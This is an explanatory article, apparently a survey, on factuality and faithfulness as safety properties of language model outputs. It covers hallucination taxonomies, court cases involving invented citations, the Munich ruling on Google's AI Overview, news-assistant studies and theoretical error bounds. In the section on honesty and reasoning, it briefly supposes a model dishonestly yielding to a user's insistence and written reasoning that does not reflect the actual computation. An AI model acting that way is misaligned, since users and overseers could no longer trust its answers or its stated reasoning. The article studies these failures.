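# Factuality and faithfulness as safety properties of language model outputs

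## What factuality and faithfulness mean

People ask language models to answer questions from memory and to report what a document contains, and each task has its own standard of correctness. Factuality is agreement between the model's output and the facts of the world. Faithfulness is agreement between the output and the source it should report, such as a document, search result or record, whether or not the source is true. Researchers use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, meaning content that a model presents as fact although it is false or the source does not support it.

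The two standards give different verdicts whenever a source is wrong. Suppose a guidebook gives 1927 as the year in which the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1937. A user pastes the page into a prompt and asks for a summary, and the model might produce any of these sentences:

| Output | Factual? | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It opened in 1937." | Yes | No |
| "It opened in 1927." | No | Yes |
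| "The guidebook says 1927." | Yes | Yes |
| "It opened in 1947." | No | No |

"The guidebook says 1927" is both factual and faithful because it correctly reports what the guidebook says, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know when the bridge opened. "The guidebook says 1927, but the bridge opened in 1937" would help that reader more. Both halves are true, and the sentence reports the guidebook correctly. However, a strict grader who checks every claim against the guidebook would mark it down because the guidebook doesn't support the second half.

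A summary that omits the date also passes the tests for both factuality and faithfulness. Any measurement of either property therefore has to count how much a model asserts as well as how often it errs.

### How the terms developed

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it originally named useful techniques such as adding plausible detail to a low-resolution picture. Its use for errors in text goes back to machine translation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) points to work from 2019 on translations unrelated to the input sentence. Because a translation always has a source, the word could only mean unfaithfulness to that source in this setting.

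The contrast between faithfulness and factuality came from research on summarisation. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had four neural systems each summarise 500 BBC articles in one sentence. Three trained annotators then marked any text in the summaries that the article did not support, and classed it as an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article that mentions Khan and the mayoralty but does not say that he had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks, such as the correct year, 2016, for an election that the article does not date.

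Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked, as did 77% of the journalists' own sentences. Introductory sentences often include background that the article never repeats, so the overall rate reflects the dataset at least as much as the systems. The intrinsic rate, which was 17% to 20% for the systems and 7% for the journalists, is better evidence of model error.

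In a second round, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google Search judged whether the hallucinated summaries were true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and another 7.8% were unfaithful but factual. Maynez and colleagues argued that true additions are acceptable if they improve the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this.

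In that second round, annotators had to mark any summary that contradicted its document as not factual. "It opened in 1937" would have counted as both unfaithful and not factual, even though it fits the paper's own definition of a factual hallucination (correct information that the document does not contain). The 7.8% therefore includes true additions but not true corrections. This probably changed little with BBC articles as sources, but it would matter a great deal with a bad guidebook. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) has the same gap. It labels each entity in a machine-written summary, such as a person, place or date, as non-hallucinated, a factual hallucination, a non-factual hallucination or an intrinsic hallucination, and it does not divide intrinsic hallucinations into true and false ones.

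The definitions had shifted by 2022. In the survey by Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is output that the source can neither support nor refute. The year 1937 in our example seems to be extrinsic under the 2020 definitions because it comes from outside the guidebook, but it is intrinsic under the 2022 definitions because it contradicts the guidebook.

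An extrinsic hallucination can be true under the newer definition. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) gives the example of a summary containing the sentence "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed". The sentence is correct, but it counts as a hallucination because the source text neither implies nor contradicts it.

This scheme fits chatbots poorly, since most questions to a chatbot come without a source document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) argues that most errors by general-purpose models are factual, and that a vocabulary built for tasks with a source no longer fits these models. It proposes a distinction that many later surveys repeat. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or invents something that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or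 from the rest of the output.

Under this broad definition, a model is unfaithful when it contradicts a supplied text, ignores an instruction (the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question), or contradicts itself (the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3). The algebra example shows that faithfulness errors and factuality errors overlap, because x = 3 is also false.

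### Where the vocabularies fail to line up

Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are easily confused with unfaithful and non-factual ones, respectively. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) nearly equates the two pairs. He illustrates both intrinsic and faithfulness hallucinations with a summary that says the US regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it. He also groups extrinsic hallucinations with factuality errors as conflicts with outside knowledge, though he concedes that the field is still working out its categories.

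The translation fails for the sentence about the goat, which is extrinsic but true and so can't be a factuality error. In the summarisation literature, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe two ways of being unfaithful, and neither label determines whether a sentence is true.

The meaning of "intrinsic" also changes when there is no source document. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. They call this error intrinsic because it contradicts the "ground truth", by which they mean the correct answer rather than anything the user supplied. They therefore allow a factuality hallucination to be either intrinsic or extrinsic.

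*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper from Meta, redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data and treats factuality as a separate matter. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the most recent Summer Olympics took place, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is out of date and therefore non-factual, but it is not a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. If a model reads a document that says the 2024 games took place in Cape Town and answers "Paris", its answer is true but is still an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

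This definition is reasonable because a model can only be expected to reproduce information it had access to, and because preventing invention requires a different fix from updating stale knowledge. But the definition is hard for outsiders to apply. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that ordinary question-answering tests don't fit it well, because researchers generally haven't established that the training data contains all the answers. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia and assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

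Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, use "faithfulness" to mean following the user's instructions and treat logical errors as a separate category. They also count true statements as hallucinations if the training data does not support them, reasoning that the model was right by luck. Read literally, their formula seems too strict, because it checks training examples one at a time and so would also count a correct conclusion that requires combining two documents as a hallucination.

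Here is what several of these schemes imply for the single output "It opened in 1937", given the faulty guidebook:

| Scheme | Verdict on "It opened in 1937" |
| --- | --- |
| Maynez and colleagues, definitions | Hallucination, apparently extrinsic, and factual |
| Maynez and colleagues, rating rule | Hallucination, not factual |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness hallucination, no factuality hallucination |
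| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination that happens to be factual |

Authors keep using "factuality" for both properties partly because the word doesn't specify what counts as the fact. Ji and colleagues point out that Maynez's group took world knowledge as the fact, while other summarisation researchers took the source document, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. The difference rarely shows in ordinary news summarisation because the article is usually right.

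In practice, a factuality score is a faithfulness score against a reference that the grader trusts and the model may never have seen. To grade a claim for truth, someone has to look it up in another text. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmarks which check output against retrieved documents measure precision relative to a chosen corpus. If the faulty guidebook were in that corpus, "It opened in 1927" would score as factual.

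*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) builds this dependence into its definitions. A model is faithful if its output follows from its evidence about the world, and factual if that evidence is also correct. A model must therefore be faithful to be factual, so if the guidebook were the model's only evidence, "It opened in 1937" would be a lucky guess. The paper's formal definition of a factual model is looser than its verbal one, requiring only that every output be true, which a lucky guesser could satisfy. The idea fits a model whose only evidence is its source better than it fits a real model, which has usually gained other evidence about famous bridges from training.

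The proposal by Liu and colleagues is the most useful for resolving this, because it requires an evaluation to specify a reference world (what is true for the test), a view (which part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). A truth function then labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In their opening example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is wrong if the passage is the authority, but correct if the real world is.

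In the guidebook example, a policy of "the source overrides outside knowledge" makes 1937 false and 1927 true, and the opposite policy reverses both. The framework doesn't specify which policy to use, since that depends on what the user wanted. It also differs from the older definitions by treating a claim that the reference cannot settle as unknown, and so not a hallucination, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted every extrinsic addition as one.

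### Honesty, calibration and written reasoning

Three other properties are easily confused with these two.

Honesty is saying what one believes. Suppose a model trained on many copies of the faulty guidebook and absorbed the date 1927. If it answers "1927", it is honest but wrong. If it had instead absorbed 1937 and answered "1927" because the user kept insisting on that year, it would be dishonest and equally wrong. The answer is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires some evidence of what the model holds to be true. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers, are one attempt to get such evidence. Whether "belief" is the right word for anything inside a model is disputed.

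A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. If such a model gives the construction dates of 100 bridges at that confidence, it gets roughly 30 wrong and is still calibrated. A model that gets 95 right but reports 60% confidence in each answer is far more factual but badly calibrated.

A chain of reasoning is faithful if the steps a model writes before its answer reflect the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model writes, "Construction began in 1933 and took about four years, so the bridge opened in 1937," and every statement is true. The model may still have recalled 1937 directly, without using the arithmetic. An experimenter could test this by changing 1933 to 1943 in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If it still concludes 1937, the answer probably did not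 depend on the written arithmetic. The word "faithfulness" causes confusion because it can also mean agreement with a source document, whereas here the "source" is a process inside the model, so no document can settle whether the reasoning is faithful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several kinds of large model, accordingly covers the evaluation of faithfulness under explainability, several chapters away from hallucination.

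### What it means to call them safety properties

Yang and colleagues define reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly. A wrong date in a summary is a reliability failure under this definition, even if it harms no one. Calling factuality or faithfulness a safety property adds the claim that failures can cause harm.

Calling factuality and faithfulness safety properties claims, in part, that failures cause harm. Ji and colleagues give two examples: a hallucinated summary of a patient's information form, and a machine translation that garbles the instructions for a medicine. Both are hypothetical, but a person could be injured simply by acting on the text. The same error in a pub quiz would injure nobody, so the claim always concerns a model in a particular use.

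Calling factuality or faithfulness a safety property implies that one can specify it and test for it. Faithfulness is easier to test because the tester has both the document and the output, and needs a rule for what counts as support. Testing factuality requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues describe as difficult to define and at times controversial. The right answer to a question can also change over time, as with questions about the latest Olympics. Before testing either property, someone must fix the reference, the date and the policy for handling conflicts.

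The hardest claim to support is that factuality and faithfulness are more than general ability. If they improved along with everything else a model can do, "safety property" would be another name for capability, and the remedy would be to wait for a better model. Some evidence from 2020 suggests that they do improve together. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the summariser whose components were first trained on a large body of general text scored highest on both overall quality and faithfulness.

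Another result in the same paper points the other way. The researchers used a separate classifier to pick, from the four systems' summaries of each article, the one that the article most probably implied. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5%, but the score for word overlap with the journalist's sentence, the standard measure of quality at the time, fell from 38.4 to 35.9. This is weak evidence that faithfulness and the usual measure of quality are at least partly separable. Three of the four candidate summaries came from poorer systems, which explains some of the drop, and a version of the classifier trained on the annotators' labels kept the gain in faithfulness while losing only about one point of overlap. The systems are also tiny by present standards.

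Abstention is better evidence that factuality is separable from ability. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure makes fewer false statements without knowing anything more, as Bang and colleagues note when they distinguish remedies for hallucination from remedies for missing knowledge. Two models can therefore store the same facts but differ widely in how often they mislead users. The difference is in how they are disposed to act when unsure, which training for greater ability does not necessarily improve.

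### The parts of a language model and how it learns

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adjusts them in two steps.

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the layer computes how relevant the other tokens are (in a text-generating model, only the earlier ones), averages their vectors, weighted by relevance, and adds the result to the token's own vector. This lets the "1927" on the guidebook page influence the word the model produces after "The bridge opened in".

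The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, it takes the vector *h* at one position and replaces it with

*h* + W₂ · f(W₁ · *h*)

where W₁ and W₂ are large tables of numbers and f is a simple function that lets some values through and suppresses others. The block cannot look at other tokens. It can only respond to what has already arrived at its position, for instance by adding information connected with the Golden Gate Bridge when the vector represents that name.

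After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

The numbers in W₁, W₂ and the corresponding tables in the attention step are the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends and are the same for every user. The vectors and other intermediate results are its activations, which the model computes anew for each text. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without any document, and it has to come from the weights. A source enters as tokens and affects the output only through activations. When the guidebook is in the prompt, 1927 comes from the tokens, while 1937 comes from the weights if the model has learned it.

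Huang and colleagues describe three stages of training, the process that sets a model's weights. Pretraining adjusts the weights on an enormous amount of text so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. The objective rewards predicting the text whether or not it is true, so a training document that wrongly dates a bridge to 1927 affects the weights just as a correct one does.

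A pretrained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer by training it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. However, Bang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that introducing new facts during fine-tuning can encourage a model to hallucinate.

In preference training, the last stage, people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. These scores stand in for human judgment, and raters don't look everything up. If raters tend to prefer a confident date to an admission of ignorance, and don't check the date, this stage will push the model towards giving dates confidently.

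## What errors in deployed systems have cost

Most of the well-documented errors come from law, consulting and news, where somebody later compares a model's output with a record. In legal and consulting work, models usually fail on factuality, by citing cases or books that don't exist. In news, assistants more often fail on faithfulness, by citing articles that don't support their claims. A German court ruled against Google over a text that failed in both ways.

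### Invented authorities in court filings and a government report

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, with quotations and internal citations. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the cases instead of correcting the record. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

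This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. He generally includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by a model. He also includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. He excludes fake citations that have no link to AI.

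The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. It held 2,184 when it was updated on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a vendor that read the page two days later. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, when the total stood at 712. The later totals imply about five a day since then. So the pace roughly doubled in late 2025 and has stayed fairly level, although it partly reflects how quickly Charlotin and his contributors find decisions.

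Counts also depend on which cases the compiler includes. The news site Zeta reported that Charlotin's database had 59 British cases when its total was 1,600. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Some of that gap is probably due to the time between the two counts.

About 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 American cases with filings by lawyers and found that in 90% of them the lawyer worked alone or in a small firm.

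Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that of 3,609 errors, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. An invented case is a failure of factuality, but a wrong description is harder to classify. If the lawyer pasted the opinion into the prompt and the model misreported it, the model was unfaithful to its source. If the model was working from memory, it made a false statement about the world, in this case about what an opinion said. Most of the decisions in the Stanford sample didn't specify which AI tool the lawyer had used, so nobody can reliably tell from such records which errors were failures of factuality and which were failures of faithfulness.

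Models can still hallucinate when they are given sources. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

The direct penalties are modest. Legal Reader puts total recorded monetary sanctions at a little over $1.15 million. ComplexDiscovery reports that the largest sum tied to one lawyer's misuse of AI was probably the $109,700 in sanctions and costs in an Oregon case. It also reports that the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit fined another party $30,000 in 2026.

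Fabricated precedents also create extra work for courts, which no one has totalled. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this*, Korean judges describe having to check whether each precedent exists before they can consider the argument built on it. One of them said that judges used to be able to trust what was written in a brief. Even experienced lawyers can fail to check carefully. In June the country's Intellectual Property Court found that none of the eight precedents in one filing existed, and the lawyer handling the case had practised for 27 years.

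Judges have made the same mistake, which is more serious because a court order binds people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a temporary restraining order that a federal judge in Mississippi issued against a state law on the teaching of diversity. A law clerk had drafted the order with an AI tool. It cited a nonexistent appellate decision, misquoted the legislation and attributed declarations to people who didn't exist. The judge called the errors clerical. On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit disagreed, vacated the preliminary injunction won by the teachers' federation that had brought the case, and sent the litigation to a different judge.

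Deloitte Australia had similar trouble with a report for a government client. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the firm reviewed the system that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) uses to enforce the conditions attached to welfare payments. A welfare academic noticed problems in the published report. In correspondence that DEWR later released, a journalist passed on the academic's concerns and asked about a book that the report attributes to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford.

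In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) counted three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment in Deloitte's report. That count was evidently incomplete, because the replacement version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The full fee was 440,000 Australian dollars, which *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) gives as about US$290,000.

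In its letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) blamed a failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes" and did not mention AI. That explanation is partly right, since anyone who had looked up the references would have found the problem. But the harm also arises because readers normally take a citation to mean that the writer has consulted a source, and a model can produce one without consulting anything. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

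### The Munich ruling and legal duties on accuracy

In all of these cases, a person presented a model's text as their own work. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich had to decide who was responsible for a model's text when nobody had presented it as their own.

In January 2026, Google displayed an AI Overview above the results of two searches that combined a publishing house's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete offers. An AI Overview is a summary that a model writes from the pages the search has found. This one began with "Yes" and presented the publisher as known for dubious practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid identification, and advised readers on what to do.

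Google's model had apparently confused the publisher with other businesses. The publisher supplied a sworn statement that it had no connection with them, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. The overview's first listed source, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two. The overview was therefore both false and unfaithful to its sources.

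The second failure was a major reason for the court's decision. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule covered the overview. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because the model had evaluated the material and arranged it in its own words, and above all because it made claims that the linked pages did not contain. The court also pointed out that Google could have compared the overview with those pages (a faithfulness check) without contacting their authors, and had not done so even after the publisher complained.

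For some claims, passing that check would not have been enough. The overview also stated that the publisher ignored written enquiries and kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. Google submitted customer reviews containing roughly similar complaints. The court also barred these claims, because German law required Google to prove them true and unverified reviews by unknown users did not do so. A model can therefore report its source accurately and still expose its operator to liability.

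The court treated the claims as untrue because Google hadn't substantiated them, and it did not investigate the publisher's customer service. The publisher had the burden of disproving a milder claim, that it worked with a particular debt collector. It had not shown that claim to be false, so the court allowed it to stand.

The injunction exposes Google to a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court awarded no damages and did not estimate lost sales, because it was enough that the accusations could seriously damage the publisher's business reputation. The ruling is provisional. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that the company announced an appeal on 12 June and described the errors as "specific and narrow". Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability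 unusual.

The duty that Google breached comes from ordinary German civil law, which protects a company's reputation against false statements whoever makes them. The more specialised European laws did little work in the case:

- The General Data Protection Regulation has required personal data to be accurate since May 2018, but it protects people, and the claimants were companies.
- The EU's AI Act has an accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, which will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The court read the Act as giving an injured party only a right to complain to a market regulator, on top of the remedies that national law already offers.
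- The Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that host or list other people's content. The court held that it did not shield Google's own statements.

Courts can also require accuracy from the people who use these tools. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one American state's court rules that requires people to verify, when they file, that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. This duty applies whatever tool the person used.

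### News answers and clinical notes

The largest study of faithfulness in deployed assistants is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions taken from audience enquiries to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In each prompt, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. They collected the answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising.

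The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found significant sourcing issues in 31%, significant accuracy issues in 20% and significant gaps in context in 14%. An answer could have several issues, so the percentages overlap.

It would be a mistake to read the 31% as a rate of unfaithfulness. It includes answers whose cited source didn't support the claim, but also answers with no source at all, which may be entirely true. One assistant accounts for much of the total, too:

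| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would fall from 45% to about 34%, and the sourcing rate from 31% to about 18%.

One of Gemini's answers failed on both factuality and faithfulness. Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that he allegedly had, relying on a Radio France segment without disclosing that it was satire. It also altered a quotation from the segment and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. Readers who clicked the link would have learned that something was wrong, but the rest would have mistaken Radio France's satire for news.

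The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since the same report argues that publishers should have more control over how AI companies use their work. Their journalists were also judging how assistants had treated their own organisations' reporting. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025, and were already improving then. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 17 of 3,113 (0.5%) compared with 3% in the earlier round.

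All of these ratings, except the one for context, concern what an answer contained or how it cited its sources. In clinical notes, the dangerous error may instead be an omission. Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. Suppose a patient mentions that she stopped taking her blood thinner two weeks ago, and the draft includes everything she said except that. Every sentence in the note is true and supported by the conversation. A grader who checked the note claim by claim would give it full marks for both factuality and faithfulness, but the next doctor would assume that she was still taking the drug.

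To catch this kind of omission, someone has to list what mattered in the conversation and check that each item is in the note. That takes longer than checking the sentences already in the note, and it requires a recording or a good memory. Readers also can't find an omission by looking up a citation, as they can with an invented court case. Incident records therefore probably undercount these omissions.

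### Answers that change from day to day

The EBU study recorded each assistant's answers over a few weeks in 2025. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tests whether a chatbot gives the same answer from one day to the next, which a single round of questions cannot show. The British fact-checking charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For its first report, staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

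Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were more mundane, such as presenting an old policy or figure as current, which some chatbots did. Several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, which could mislead someone in Scotland about their entitlements. Full Fact also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

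A chatbot can be wrong one day and right the next, which makes its errors hard to investigate. Someone who acts on a wrong answer on Sunday and complains on Monday may find that the chatbot now gives the correct one. In the Munich case, Google pointed out that the disputed overview no longer appeared and that a newer one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other business. The court replied that nothing guaranteed the old text would not return.

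Variation also limits what a single test can show. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question on one day in ten, an auditor who asks once will probably record a correct answer. Asking once a day for ten days would give the auditor about a 65% chance of seeing the error at least once, if the days were independent.

### How small error rates become large harms

A model can be right about nearly every individual claim and still produce mostly flawed documents. Suppose a report contains 50 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that the whole report is free of error is

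0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 64% of such reports contain at least one mistake, although the average report has only one. To make 95% of the reports free of error, the model would need to get about 99.9% of its claims right, which means cutting its error rate from one claim in fifty to roughly one in a thousand.

Real errors are not independent. In the Munich case, the model merged two businesses, and several of its false claims about the publisher followed from that one confusion. When errors cluster like this, a given error rate leaves more documents without errors, but the ones with errors have more of them. In the extreme case, a 2% error rate would mean that 98% of reports were perfect and every claim in the other 2% was wrong. The calculation for 50 independent claims is best read as an illustration of how errors accumulate, since no one has measured how they cluster in legal briefs or consultants'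 reports.

The harm also depends on whether anyone checks the text before acting on it, and people may be less likely to check fluent prose. Google argued in the Munich case that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that the overview read as a complete statement and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every linked page.

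The available figures fit this account. A Swiss newsletter article by swissvox about the ruling, *Google haftet für Fehler von «AI Overview»*, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that only about 1% of users click the source links in an AI Overview. The EBU report cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

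Neither the Pew figure nor the BBC figure isolates the effect of fluency. People also skip the links when they are in a hurry or don't care much about the question, and skipping them is probably harmless for a question like how tall a building is. Measuring the effect of style would require giving readers the same errors in polished and in clumsy prose and counting how many they looked up. The two figures show only that most users of these summaries don't check them against the sources.

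### What incident records leave out

None of the court databases counts all the filings people prepared with AI, and nobody knows that total for 2026, so the 2,184 cases can't be turned into an error rate. The number of cases could rise even as the tools improve if use grows faster than reliability, which is quite plausible. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

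The records are also selective. A case enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices the error, the court writes about it, and the decision reaches him. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up a citation that hurts their client, so invented sources are probably more likely to come to light in litigation than in most other settings. A consultant's report has no opposing side, and the errors in Deloitte's came out because one academic knew the literature. Selection also makes it hard to say who is most at risk. Small firms could dominate the Stanford sample because they check less, because they rely on cheaper tools, or because larger firms catch their errors before filing. Small firms are also numerous, so the 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing their share of all filings.

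The EBU study has a denominator because journalists rated a known set of answers, but it measured the quality of those answers, not their effects on readers. Its overall rate also depends on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

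Most of these records contain no comparable figure for people. Lawyers misdescribed precedents before 2023, and Charlotin's database excludes fake citations with no connection to AI, so it can't show whether briefs have become less reliable overall. Doctors also forget things that patients tell them. A human comparison can change how we interpret an error rate. Maynez and colleagues found a high rate of unsupported material in machine summaries, but the journalists' own sentences had a similar rate.

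## What theory says about unavoidable errors and possible guarantees

Incident records show that models make errors, but not whether better engineering could remove them. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions about the model, especially whether it is allowed to decline to answer.

### Why generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

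In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every document in the training data were true. Their proof connects the task of generating valid statements to the task of judging whether a given statement is valid or an error, which they call Is-It-Valid.

Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every text. We can use it as a judge by accepting statements with a probability above some cut-off and rejecting the rest. If the training data doesn't contain enough information to judge statements well, this judge will make mistakes, and the proof shows that the model must then generate errors too.

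Call the set of plausible true statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. Half the statements in the judging test come from the training distribution, which is all true by assumption, and half are random picks from E. With a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements,

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's own output lands above the cut-off and how often real text does.

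The proof adds two sources of false output. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the false statements. The model gives each of those a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of what it generates. Now suppose the judge also rejects 10% of real text. Then 10% of the model's output, give or take δ, must fall below the cut-off. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that low-probability output, and the rest is false. Adding the two parts gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

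The bound is nearly exact for a birthday that never occurs in the training data. Of the 365 possible statements, 364 are false. A model with no information about the date gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them and is wrong about the true statements, which make up half the test. The judging error is 1/2 and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

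### Facts that appear once in the training data

For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate that one could in principle compute from the training data. The bound is roughly the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

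The errors in the proof come from facts the model has never seen. The proof uses singletons, the facts the model has seen only once, just to estimate how common those unseen facts are. It does not show that models forget the singletons themselves. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species.

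The full bound has correction terms. With N training examples, a singleton rate of s, and 364 wrong answers per question, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

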